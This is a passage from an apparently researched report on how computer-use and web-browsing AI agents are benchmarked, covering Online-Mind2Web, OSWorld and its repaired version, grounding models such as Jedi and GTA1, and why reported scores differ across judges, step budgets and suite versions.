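Xue and colleagues then built a harder suite, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Of the 650 original Mind2Web tasks they checked, 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. The new suite combines 167 original tasks with 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related suite and 75 new ones. They removed ambiguous requests and sites with strong protection against bots. They graded the tasks by how many steps a person needed, with 83 easy (up to five), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (eleven or more). The simple search agent completed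 22% of a sample of 100 tasks. It completed about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

The researchers ran six agents on the full suite. They started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows each agent's result beside its WebVoyager score, where Akkil and colleagues list one.

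| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Browser Use fell by 59 points, Agent-E by 45 and Operator by 26. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did slightly better than Browser Use and Agent-E, which came out later. All three used GPT-4o in this test, so the newer scaffolds brought no measurable improvement on these tasks.

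Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 held up reasonably well. Both relied on models that their developers had trained to use computers, but so did Claude Computer Use 3.5, which scored no better than the GPT-4o agents, so that training can't be the whole explanation. Even the two leaders did much worse as tasks became longer. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks but 32.4% of the hard ones, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* list. Across all six agents, the average success rate fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard.

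Operator did better partly because it used the sites' filters, searched within pages with Ctrl+F and went back to check that it had met every condition. The weaker agents typed broad keywords into search boxes, and often overlooked requirements or gave up early. Operator's thoroughness made it slow. It took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. Of its errors, 57.7% still involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, and another 19.6% involved navigation.

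The drop in scores has several causes, including lenient judging. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method to the new runs, with GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with people only 73.9% of the time. It often accepted runs whose final answer contained invented details. Lenient judging may have inflated Browser Use's score, but Agent-E lost 45 points even though people had graded its WebVoyager runs too. For Agent-E, the harder tasks and the ban on Google Search are likelier explanations. The study shows that WebVoyager scores were a poor guide to performance on a wider range of sites, but it does not prove that every reported score was wrong for WebVoyager's own tasks.

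Human grading is too slow for routine use, so the researchers also designed an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them with the record of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. It does not use the agent's final answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it calculated differed from human-graded rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

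### How developers responded

Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, accepted much of the criticism and revised WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues, most of whom work there, replaced trivial tasks, specified which website the agent must use, and made dates update automatically. The new version has 535 tasks, with written criteria for success. When people graded Operator on it, the agent completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its results ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The revised tasks are harder, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure how far off OpenAI's figure was. The testers were also assessing a competitor's product.

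Other developers soon reported much higher scores on Online-Mind2Web. Yutori, a start-up with its own agent, Navigator, published results for four systems run under the same settings and graded by both people and WebJudge.

| System | Graded by people | Graded by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

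For three of the four agents, the human and WebJudge scores differ by more than 11 points, far more than the average gap in the original study. The ranking also changes, with Claude 4.5 last according to people and second according to WebJudge. Automatic scores on this suite can therefore mislead even when the same judge scores every agent.

The highest scores mostly come from developers' own tests. Steel.dev lists 88.2% for ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, 90.0% for TinyFish and 90.5% for a browser tool running Claude Opus 4.6. TinyFish and the makers of the browser tool published all 300 of their runs, so outsiders can check them. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 working from screenshots alone, up from 70.9% for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, but hasn't released the runs. Browser Use's cloud service is the top entry at 97.0%. Its developers built their own judge, an agent based on Anthropic's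 software, so their score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Independent tests by Princeton University researchers for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gave much lower scores. The researchers ran 12 models in two existing scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best result was 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use reached 40.0% but cost $1,577, about nine times as much as the leader. The tests used general-purpose, open scaffolds and models from 2025, so the results don't contradict the later scores above 90%, but they show that a strong model doesn't reach such scores in every scaffold.

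The suite's maintainers now rank human-graded and automatically graded results separately. Under the rules on OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, agents must start on the specified website, and developers must leave the agent's own statements out of the record that WebJudge reads. Developers can also pay for outside human grading, which takes a few days.

Bot checks are a growing problem on live sites. *Back to Basics* found that they became more frequent as more requests came from one address. The study ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes between tasks, but still had to drop nine of Online-Mind2Web's sites. When a site uses bot checks, a failure may reflect the site's defences more than the agent's ability.

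### Longer tasks on the live web

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web exceed 90%, which leaves little room to tell the best agents apart. Newer suites use longer tasks. Browser Use's BU Bench has 100 tasks on live sites that involve searching, filling in forms, reading PDFs and combining information from several sources. According to the company's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80% in 2026, 12 percentage points more than the next-best model, GPT-5.5. Browser Use ran every model in its own open-source scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the results describe the models only within that product.

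Fable completed 23 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, while GPT-5.5 completed 11 that Fable failed. GPT-5.5 often left multi-part tasks unfinished, whereas Fable kept better track of conditions over a long run. Sixteen of Fable's 20 failures were wrong answers, such as answers about the wrong person or product, and the other four hit the 30-minute limit. Running Fable on the full test cost $580.87, or nearly $6 per task, far more than running any other model. Browser Use has since moved to a newer version of the suite, so later scores may not be comparable with these results.

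The tasks in *Odysseys*, from Carnegie Mellon University, are longer still. 248 people in the United States and Britain shared and labelled parts of their browsing history, which produced 2,380 records. The researchers kept 696 of these and had GPT-5.4 join related ones into longer tasks. They also wrote some tasks themselves and had the model generate others, for a total of 200. The instructions average 272 words. One of the hardest tasks is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, places to stay and local food.

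Each task has about six requirements, which a judge model checks one at a time to give both a strict and a partial score. *Odysseys* compares this method with human grading on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's strict verdicts agreed with those of human graders 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the WebJudge method.

In an April 2026 test of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a strict score of 44.5% and a partial score of 68.9%. GPT-5.4 had a strict score of 33.5% and a partial score of 55.4%. Both models had scored above 90% on Online-Mind2Web in developer-run tests, but those scores did not carry over to long tasks across several sites.

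In September 2026, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gave a strict score of 66.3% and a partial score of 80.4% on *Odysseys* for UI-Venus-2-27B, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces. The strict score is 21.8 points above the previous best from five months earlier, but this time the model's own developers ran the test.

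## October 2024 to mid-2025: models trained to read screens and click

In early 2024 the best desktop agents worked from a text description of the screen, because they couldn't click accurately from a screenshot. By July 2025, agents that saw only screenshots had raised the best score on the original OSWorld from 12% to 45%. Some developers trained a single model to read the screen, plan and click. Others used a general model to plan and trained a much smaller one to find where to click.

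The table shows the main scores on the original suite. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) collected most of them to compare with its own system, which is in the last row.

| Reported | System | Step budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree | 15 | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14.9% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved prompt | 50 | 22.0% |
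| January 2025 | UI-TARS-72B (ByteDance) | 50 | 24.6% |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent (OpenAI) | 200 | 38.1% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0% |
| April 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 (ByteDance) | 100 | 42.5% |
| May 2025 | Computer-Using Agent, o3 version | 200 | 42.9% |
| July 2025 | GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% |

The step budgets range from 15 to 200, so part of the rise reflects longer runs.

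### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer from screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, it completed 14.9% (±3.6 points) of OSWorld's tasks within the usual limit of 15 steps. That was less than three points above the previous record, which GPT-4 set using the accessibility tree. The gain was larger among agents that used only screenshots, where Anthropic put the next-best score at 7.8%.

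Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude clicks on something by counting how many pixels it has to move the cursor across and down. Language models are often bad at counting, so Anthropic had to train this skill. Claude practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety Anthropic gave it no internet access during training. Its developers were surprised by how quickly what it learned carried over to other software. Claude also retried tasks when it ran into obstacles.

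Anthropic then improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps, which raised the score to 22.0%. Based on the published percentages, Claude completed 81 tasks instead of 55. Completed office tasks rose from 9 to 21 and those in professional software from 12 to 20, but completed operating-system tasks fell from 13 to 10. Claude completed only 11 of the 101 tasks that involve several applications. Since Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

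The model still couldn't drag or zoom. It saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. While Anthropic's staff were recording a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage.

### OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent

Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or rewards used in the model's reinforcement learning.

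OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that the agent had one attempt at each task and up to 200 steps. The prompt told it to copy and paste text instead of retyping it, to stay on a website that was already open, and to say so if a task was infeasible. That last instruction may have helped with the 8% of tasks that are impossible by design. OpenAI also moved Ubuntu's dock, the bar of application icons, from the left of the screen to the right, and found that this slightly improved performance.

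The gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller when both agents had the same step budget. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, list Operator at 19.7% with 15 steps and 32.6% with 50. That puts it about 5 and 11 points ahead of Claude, rather than the 16 points between the two headline scores. (Xie was also the first author of the OSWorld paper.)

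OSWorld's maintainers later tested the version that OpenAI offers to outside developers and got a lower score, 30.5% at 100 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' results. The maintainers used the repaired suite, their own agent code and half the step budget, so their result doesn't show that the 38.1% was wrong.

In OpenAI's own small trials, the agent created a shopping list in the to-do application Todoist in all ten attempts, but correctly formatted a short text in an unfamiliar HTML editor in only four of ten. It often made mistakes when editing text, and it resorted to trial and error on interfaces it had rarely seen in training. It found a suitable London concert hall on a venue-rental site in three of ten attempts, and in eight of ten when the prompt included exact hours and an instruction to check the filters.

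### A planner and a grounding model

General models could often describe what to click but not locate it on the screen. ScreenSpot tests this skill, called grounding, with 1,272 instructions, each paired with a screenshot and a single correct target. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* that GPT-4o found only 18.3% of the targets.

Researchers divided the work between two models. A general model, the planner, receives the task, the screenshot and a record of earlier steps, then describes the next target, such as the heart button under a Pokémon shirt. A grounding model receives this description with the same screenshot and returns pixel coordinates, and the scaffold clicks there. Key presses need no coordinates, so they bypass the grounding model. Developers can replace the planner without retraining the grounding model.

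Researchers train a grounding model on many screenshots labelled with each element's position and a description of it. Gou and colleagues got most of their screenshots from web pages, whose code gives the exact position of every button and link and often its purpose. They described each element by its appearance, its function, or its position relative to its neighbours. They generated the positional descriptions with simple rules. For the others, they used labels in the page's code or had an image-reading model write descriptions, which a language model then shortened.

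The collection had 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, about 90% of them from this web process. The researchers trained UGround, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write the coordinates of an element's centre as ordinary text. It found 73.3% of ScreenSpot's targets. Although it was never trained on desktop screenshots, it found 82.5% of the text targets and 63.6% of the icons in desktop programs.

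In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) thought desktop examples were essential. They wrote programs that explored real Windows and macOS machines, a virtual Linux machine and a simulated Android phone. The programs took the names and positions of elements from the accessibility tree, chose one to operate, and recorded the resulting screen. With web pages added, the dataset contained more than 13 million elements on 2.3 million screenshots, of which 54,000 showed desktops. In the team's tests, a model trained only on web pages did poorly on desktop and mobile screens. UGround's desktop results suggest that desktop examples may not be essential, but the two teams used different base models and data, so it remained unclear how much desktop data a grounding model needs.

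Wu and colleagues also tested how much grounding contributes to completing whole tasks. They had GPT-4o plan and act on OSWorld, but replaced the coordinates in its actions with those from a grounding model. GPT-4o scored 5.03% alone, 9.21% with the older grounding model SeeClick, and 14.63% with OS-Atlas-Base-7B. Better coordinates therefore almost tripled the score with the same planner, but the agent still failed 85% of the tasks. With OS-Atlas-Base-7B, it completed four of the 15 tasks in the email program Thunderbird and two of the 47 spreadsheet tasks, while GPT-4o alone had completed none of them.

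Xie, Deng and their co-authors extended this approach in May 2025 with Jedi, a collection of 4 million new examples. They assembled it from three kinds of material:

- Icons came from software repositories and websites, and from the program files of desktop applications.
- For components such as sliders and drop-down menus, a language model wrote small working interfaces. The researchers then displayed these and recorded the position of each part.
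- Whole layouts came from design templates and from screenshots of real applications.

GPT-4o and Claude wrote descriptions of what the elements looked like and did. Training the 7-billion-parameter model, Jedi-7B, took about 30 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. With GPT-4o as the planner, Jedi-7B reached 22.7% on OSWorld in 15 steps and 27.0% in 100, averaged over four runs. These scores matched those of some models trained specifically to use computers.

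Some of Jedi's screenshots came from agents' earlier runs on OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, the two suites its developers used to test it. Wu and colleagues also used OSWorld's virtual machine to collect their Linux examples. Models learn from this material where things are on the screen, not how to complete the tasks. Still, both models were trained on the same kinds of screens as those in the tests, so their gains might be smaller on unfamiliar software.

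Grounding also requires some knowledge of software. Annotators rewrote the instructions in a test of 564 examples from OSWorld screens so that following them required no such knowledge. For example, they replaced a reference to the filter function with a description of the button, which has a funnel icon and sits next to the search settings. With the new instructions, Jedi-7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.8%. A planner that describes the target's appearance can therefore prevent some misplaced clicks.

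A wrong plan is harder for the grounding model to detect. The team added more than 2.6 million examples with mismatched instructions and screenshots to train Jedi to reject requests for elements missing from the screen, but Jedi-7B rejected only 7.4% of such requests in the test. If a plan calls for clicking a nonexistent button, the grounding model will usually click somewhere anyway.

### Rewarding any click that lands on the target

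Most earlier grounding models learned to predict the exact centre of an element. Savarese and colleagues objected that this penalises harmless differences, since a click anywhere on a button works. For GTA1, they used reinforcement learning with a simpler reward:

r = 1 if the click falls inside the target's box, and r = 0 otherwise

For each screenshot and instruction, the model proposes eight positions. The training method then compares each reward with the average for the group:

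advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight clicks hit the target, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight hit or all eight miss, every advantage is zero, so the model learns most from targets it hits only some of the time.

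This reward works only if the recorded boxes are accurate. Animations and slow-loading pages can shift an element away from its recorded position. The team therefore ran a separate detector on each screenshot and discarded any example whose recorded box did not sufficiently overlap any element the detector found. They sampled 70,000 examples for training, far fewer than the millions used for Jedi or OS-Atlas.

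GTA1-7B needed so few partly because it started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which could already find elements. The new training raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.4% on ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, and from 64.2% to 67.7% on the OSWorld screens with rewritten instructions. More elaborate training did not help overall. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro test, GTA1-7B scored 50.1% with the simple reward, 46.9% when training also required it to write out its reasoning, and 42.2% when training also required it to predict the target's whole box.

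The full GTA1 agent adds a judge model. At each step, the planner suggests eight actions and the judge picks one to carry out. Unlike best-of-N, this takes only one run of the task. With o3 and a 100-step budget, choosing among eight suggestions raised the score on the original OSWorld from 43.4% to 45.2%, a gain of about seven tasks.

### One model for the whole task

A single model avoids the handover between planner and grounding model, but it has to learn both jobs. Training usually begins with trajectories, which are step-by-step records of tasks. For each step, the model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the earlier actions, and learns to predict the next action in the record. One version of OS-Atlas is trained this way. It outputs a short thought, an action type and any details the action needs, such as coordinates.

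Combining trajectories from different sources can give a model conflicting names for the same action, such as "tap" and "click". Wu and colleagues converted the trajectories to a common format, which cut the number of action types from 17 to 10 and improved results on unfamiliar tasks.

ByteDance's UI-TARS models are among the best-known examples of the single-model approach. *UI-TARS* (2025) treats perception, action, reasoning and learning from earlier experience as separate parts of training. According to Xie, Deng and their co-authors, the models rely on manually labelled data, which ByteDance hasn't published.

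The 72-billion-parameter model scored higher on OSWorld when its training went beyond imitation. One version, trained to copy example answers, scored 18.8% with a 50-step limit. A second version was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same situation to train a model to favour the better one. This version scored 24.6% with the same limit, a gain of about 21 tasks.

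Models that learn by copying demonstrations also rarely see the screens that follow their own mistakes, because the people recording the demonstrations mostly do the right thing. With reinforcement learning, a model can practise whole tasks and encounter those screens. But a single reward at the end of a task may be the only feedback on dozens of actions, whereas GTA1's grounding model gets a reward for every click. ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train UI-TARS-2, which reached 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified in October 2025. An earlier UI-TARS model had scored 41.8% with the same step budget, though ByteDance may have changed much else between the two.

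The University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI trained OpenCUA, a family of open models, on recordings of people doing computer tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, with a limit of 100 steps per task, the success rate rose with model size, from 26.6% with 7 billion parameters to 34.8% with 32 billion and 45.0% for an early release with 72 billion. Each figure is the average of three runs with similar results, so the differences between these models are more reliable than most on the leaderboard.

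The maintainers also tested two generations of Claude under the same conditions. With 50 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%. Neither did better with 100 steps. The version of OpenAI's agent they tested scored 31.3% with 50 steps, so by mid-2025 a general model had outscored one built specifically for computer use.

XLANG Lab attributed the success of leading models mainly to large collections of human trajectories, but it also thought that better general training and reasoning helped, even when developers weren't aiming at computer use. The best evidence for the second explanation is OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model. With a limit of 15 steps, o3 scored 9.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o on the original suite with the same limit. With 100 steps, o3 reached 23.0%.

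### How much a grounding model added to o3

The maintainers' tests of o3 show most clearly what happened when a capable planner no longer had to find its own targets on the screen. The table shows results on OSWorld-Verified, taken from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Code allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | No |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% | No |
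| o3 with GTA1 | – | 48.6% | 53.1% | Yes |

When allowed 100 steps, o3 completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B as it did alone. With Jedi-7B, it did far better in 15 steps than it did alone in 100. This suggests that o3 often chose the right action but wasted many steps on clicks that missed.

The 28-point gain can't all be credited to grounding. Jedi and GTA1 are complete agents with their own prompts, action formats and ways of recording earlier steps. o3 had to write coordinates itself when it worked alone, but in the combined systems it described its targets in words, which language models are much better prepared to do. To isolate the grounding model's contribution, the maintainers would have had to keep the prompt and available actions the same and replace only the coordinates, as Wu and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

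GTA1 differs from o3 alone in even more ways. Its planner can open a file by name, select a passage by giving its first and last words, and write values straight into spreadsheet cells. These actions avoid clicks that an agent could get wrong. The prompt for o3 includes instructions to use keyboard shortcuts where possible and to save files before finishing. GTA1 also adds a judge that picks among eight suggested actions.

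However, code can't explain most of the improvement, because the Jedi system gained 28 points without it. GTA1's further 2.1 points are too few to show that its grounding model is better. They amount to about eight tasks, each system was run only once at this setting, and Jedi-7B scored higher with 50 steps.

Jedi's results with GPT-4o suggest that planning mattered about as much as grounding.

| Planner | Alone | With Jedi-7B, 100 steps |
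|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original OSWorld | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3, OSWorld-Verified | 23.0% | 51.0% |

Adding Jedi-7B raised GPT-4o's score by 22 points and o3's by 28. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the score by 18 points without the grounding model and 24 with it. These are rough estimates because the two planners were tested on different versions of the suite. Neither change alone raised the score from 5% to 51%.

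### Tiny targets and the remaining failures

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding under much harder conditions. Its screenshots come from 23 applications, including engineering design, science and image-editing programs, and measure up to 3840 by 2160 pixels, four times as many pixels as OSWorld's default screen. The model receives a short instruction and gives one position, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target.

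GPT-4o found 1.3% of the text targets and none of the icons. Among models trained to use computers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.7%, Operator 36.6% and UI-TARS-1.5 61.6%. GTA1-32B, the larger version of GTA1's grounding model, reached 63.6% in 2025. It found 78.9% of the text targets but only 38.9% of the icons. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 reached 87.3% without tools.

Larger images probably account for part of the later progress. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives a limit of 1.15 megapixels for the Claude 4.6 models and 3.75 megapixels for Claude Opus 4.7. A full ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, at about 8.3 megapixels, exceeds both limits. When it is scaled down to fit, a button 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 7 pixels under the older limit and 13 under the newer one. Even an ordinary OSWorld screenshot, at 2.1 megapixels, exceeds the older limit. Anthropic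 recommends larger screenshots for Opus 4.7 because they noticeably improve its results.

Xie, Deng and their co-authors consider ScreenSpot-Pro artificially difficult because few people work at such high resolutions. If they are right, a model that scores 87% there should misplace far fewer clicks on OSWorld's screens. Small error rates still add up over a task: an agent with 95% accuracy per click and no chance to correct mistakes would make six clicks without an error only about 74% of the time. In practice, an agent can often try again, so its success also depends on whether it notices a missed click.

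Results for the two sizes of GTA1's grounding model suggest that by late 2025 better grounding brought only small gains on whole tasks. All the OSWorld-Verified runs in the table had 100 steps.

| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-Verified with o3 | OSWorld-Verified with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 63.6% | 55.4% | 63.4% |

The larger model found many more of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets, but using it added only about 2 points on OSWorld-Verified. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner added about 8, although GPT-5 also had a different prompt. On Windows Agent Arena, changing the planner made almost no difference, and all four combinations scored between 47.9% and 51.2%.

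Gou and colleagues had seen signs of this shift in 2024. They examined samples of failures from three single-step tests and found that planning errors were the main cause in each. Most often, the planner accurately described the wrong element. In other cases, it described something that wasn't on the screen, or described the target too vaguely for even a person to identify. Grounding errors remained common for icons with program-specific meanings, such as the two cartoon people that stand for the contact list in Microsoft Outlook.

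## July 2025: repairs to tasks and checkers, and what they did to scores

By mid-2025, some OSWorld tasks no longer worked and some checkers rejected correct results. In July 2025 the maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Most earlier scores come from the original suite and most later ones from the repaired version, so the repairs could account for part of the rise in success rates. Agents that ran on both versions with the same step budget scored between about one point lower and about eight points higher on the repaired version.

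### How the suite decayed

The maintainers had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before they released OSWorld in April 2024. According to XLANG Lab, they still collected about 300 reports of problems over the next 15 months. Many came from live websites. Some had begun to block automated visitors or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The connection-testing site speedtest.net had removed its option to export results, which changed what one task required.

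A website redesign can also break a checker while the task itself stays possible. Some checkers looked for an element at a fixed place in a page's code and could not find it after a redesign. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. They estimated that this lowered the Chrome score of ByteDance's UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that UI-TARS would have passed all 13 broken tasks. That would change its score on the full suite of 369 tasks by only 3.5 points.

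Other problems had been there from the start. One instruction asked for a purple background without specifying the shade, and another told the agent to fill "all blank cells" without giving a range. A third asked the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it was already unavailable, and it was unclear whether the agent should report success or declare the task impossible.

Some tasks that the maintainers had labelled impossible turned out to be possible. They thought the background in the code editor VS Code couldn't be changed because it has no built-in option for this, but agents found that they could install an extension. The checker failed these agents because it only accepted the answer that the task was impossible.

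### How the maintainers repaired it

About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs. They mostly changed the checkers and edited instructions only when they considered it absolutely necessary.

In one task, the agent must "change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing" in a document with an empty line between them. It can format each paragraph separately, which leaves the empty line unchanged, or select both at once, which double-spaces the empty line too. Either result satisfies the instruction, but the two files differ, so a checker with a single gold file rejects one of them. For such tasks, the maintainers added more gold files and gave full marks for a match with any of them.

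A similar problem affected a task to join two CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text. The instruction doesn't mention the header rows, so an agent could keep both, which puts a row of column names in the middle of the data, or drop the second one. The maintainers decided to accept every valid way of joining the files.

In another task, the fault was in how the harness set up the computer. The agent has to copy a picture from the desktop into a document, at the place "where my cursor is located". To put the cursor on the ninth line, the harness opened the document and pressed the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor didn't reach the ninth line, and an agent that followed the instruction could put the picture in the wrong place. The repaired harness waits for the file to open before pressing any keys.

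For web tasks, the maintainers rewrote many checkers to read the page's address instead of its layout, which changes more often. They replaced the ticket site SeatGeek, which blocked agents too aggressively, with a similar site, Ticketek. For office tasks, they made checkers ignore harmless differences such as a missing dollar sign, and they installed fonts whose absence had changed how documents looked. One check that compares text documents now gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

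Most of these changes let more correct work pass, so they should raise scores. But the maintainers also narrowed some instructions with phrases such as "using only built-in features", which rule out some workarounds and could lower scores. The reports came largely from organisations that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Developers have more reason to report successes that a checker rejected than failures that it accepted, so the repairs may have removed more of the errors that lowered scores than of those that raised them.

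### Central runs and a verified leaderboard

Before the update, developers usually ran OSWorld on their own computers, and XLANG Lab noticed that results seemed to depend on the computers' speed. On a slow machine, a program may not be ready when the harness or the agent tries to use it. The maintainers therefore followed the example of Windows Agent Arena and set up a shared way to run the suite on Amazon's cloud service. This setup runs up to 50 virtual machines at once and cuts a full test from more than ten hours to minutes.

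Moving to the cloud caused new delays. LibreOffice at first took a minute to open on a new machine, so the maintainers halved the size of the machine's stored image and adjusted its disk settings. They also moved the task files off Google Drive, which had blocked downloads for everyone whenever too many people requested the files.

To list an agent on the new verified leaderboard, developers must let the maintainers publish its code and a report on how it works, though they can keep access to the underlying model private. The maintainers usually run the agent themselves, but institutions they trust can instead submit monitoring data and step-by-step records of their own runs.

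### The same agents before and after

The table compares scores on the two versions of the suite at equal step budgets. Most of the original scores come from the comparison in the *GTA1* paper, and the later ones come from Yutori's copy of the verified leaderboard. The original scores for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent come from Xie, Deng and their co-authors, who listed them under Operator.

| Agent | Step budget | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change in points |
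|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
| Computer-Using Agent | 15 | 19.7% | 26.0% | +6.3 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 15 | 22.7% | 24.0% | +1.3 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |
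| Computer-Using Agent | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 |

The same agent's score varies from run to run. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports three runs of its 72-billion-parameter model on OSWorld-Verified with identical settings. The model completed 166, 158 and 162 tasks, for success rates of 46.1%, 43.9% and 45.1%. The number of tasks it completed in the presentation program Impress varied between 20 and 25. Changes of one or two points in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the four largest changes, all gains, are harder to explain that way.

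By contrast, OpenAI's agent scored 1.3 points lower on the repaired version when both versions were run with 50 steps. The best-known scores show a larger drop, from the 38.1% OpenAI reported to the maintainers' best result of 31.3%, but OpenAI allowed 200 steps and the maintainers allowed 50.

But the step budget doesn't explain everything. On the original suite, the agent's score rose by 5.5 points between 50 and 200 steps, but in the maintainers' tests it scored 30.5% with 100 steps, slightly less than with 50. The maintainers' agent code, or the model version they tested, could have kept the agent from using the extra steps well.

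Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same step budget in both tests and gained 7.6 points, or about 27 tasks. The repairs are a likely cause, but the maintainers again wrote the code that connected the model to the computer. They adjusted this code in preliminary runs, so a better prompt may account for some of the gain.

The change in Claude Sonnet 4's score is uncertain because *ComputerRL* (2025) lists 30.7% for it on the original suite without giving a step budget. On the repaired suite, the maintainers measured 31.2% with 15 steps, 43.9% with 50 and 41.4% with 100. The score rose by only 0.5 points if the original run allowed 15 steps, but by almost 11 if it allowed 100.

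The same comparison also overstates the effect of the repairs on UI-TARS-72B. The model scored 24.6% on the original suite with 50 steps and 27.1% on the repaired one with 100. With 50 steps on both, the gain is about half as large. The two agents that *ComputerRL* introduces scored slightly lower on the repaired suite, falling from 48.1% to 47.3% and from 48.9% to 48.0%.

It isn't clear why the UI-TARS models gained so little compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ByteDance was among the companies that reported problems with the suite, and many developers were running modified copies, so ByteDance's earlier scores may already have benefited from some corrections. The largest UI-TARS-1.5 model's two scores may also come from different versions, because the leaderboard lists the later score under UI-TARS-250705.

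The repairs matter most for comparisons across the summer of 2025. GTA1-7B with o3 held the record on the original suite at 45.2% and scored 53.1% on the repaired one. In August, CoAct-1, which writes code as well as clicking, reached 59.9% on the repaired suite with the same limit of 100 steps, a lead of 6.8 points. Comparing its score with GTA1's original 45.2% gives a gap of 14.7 points, but just over half of that gap appeared without any change to GTA1's planner or grounding model.

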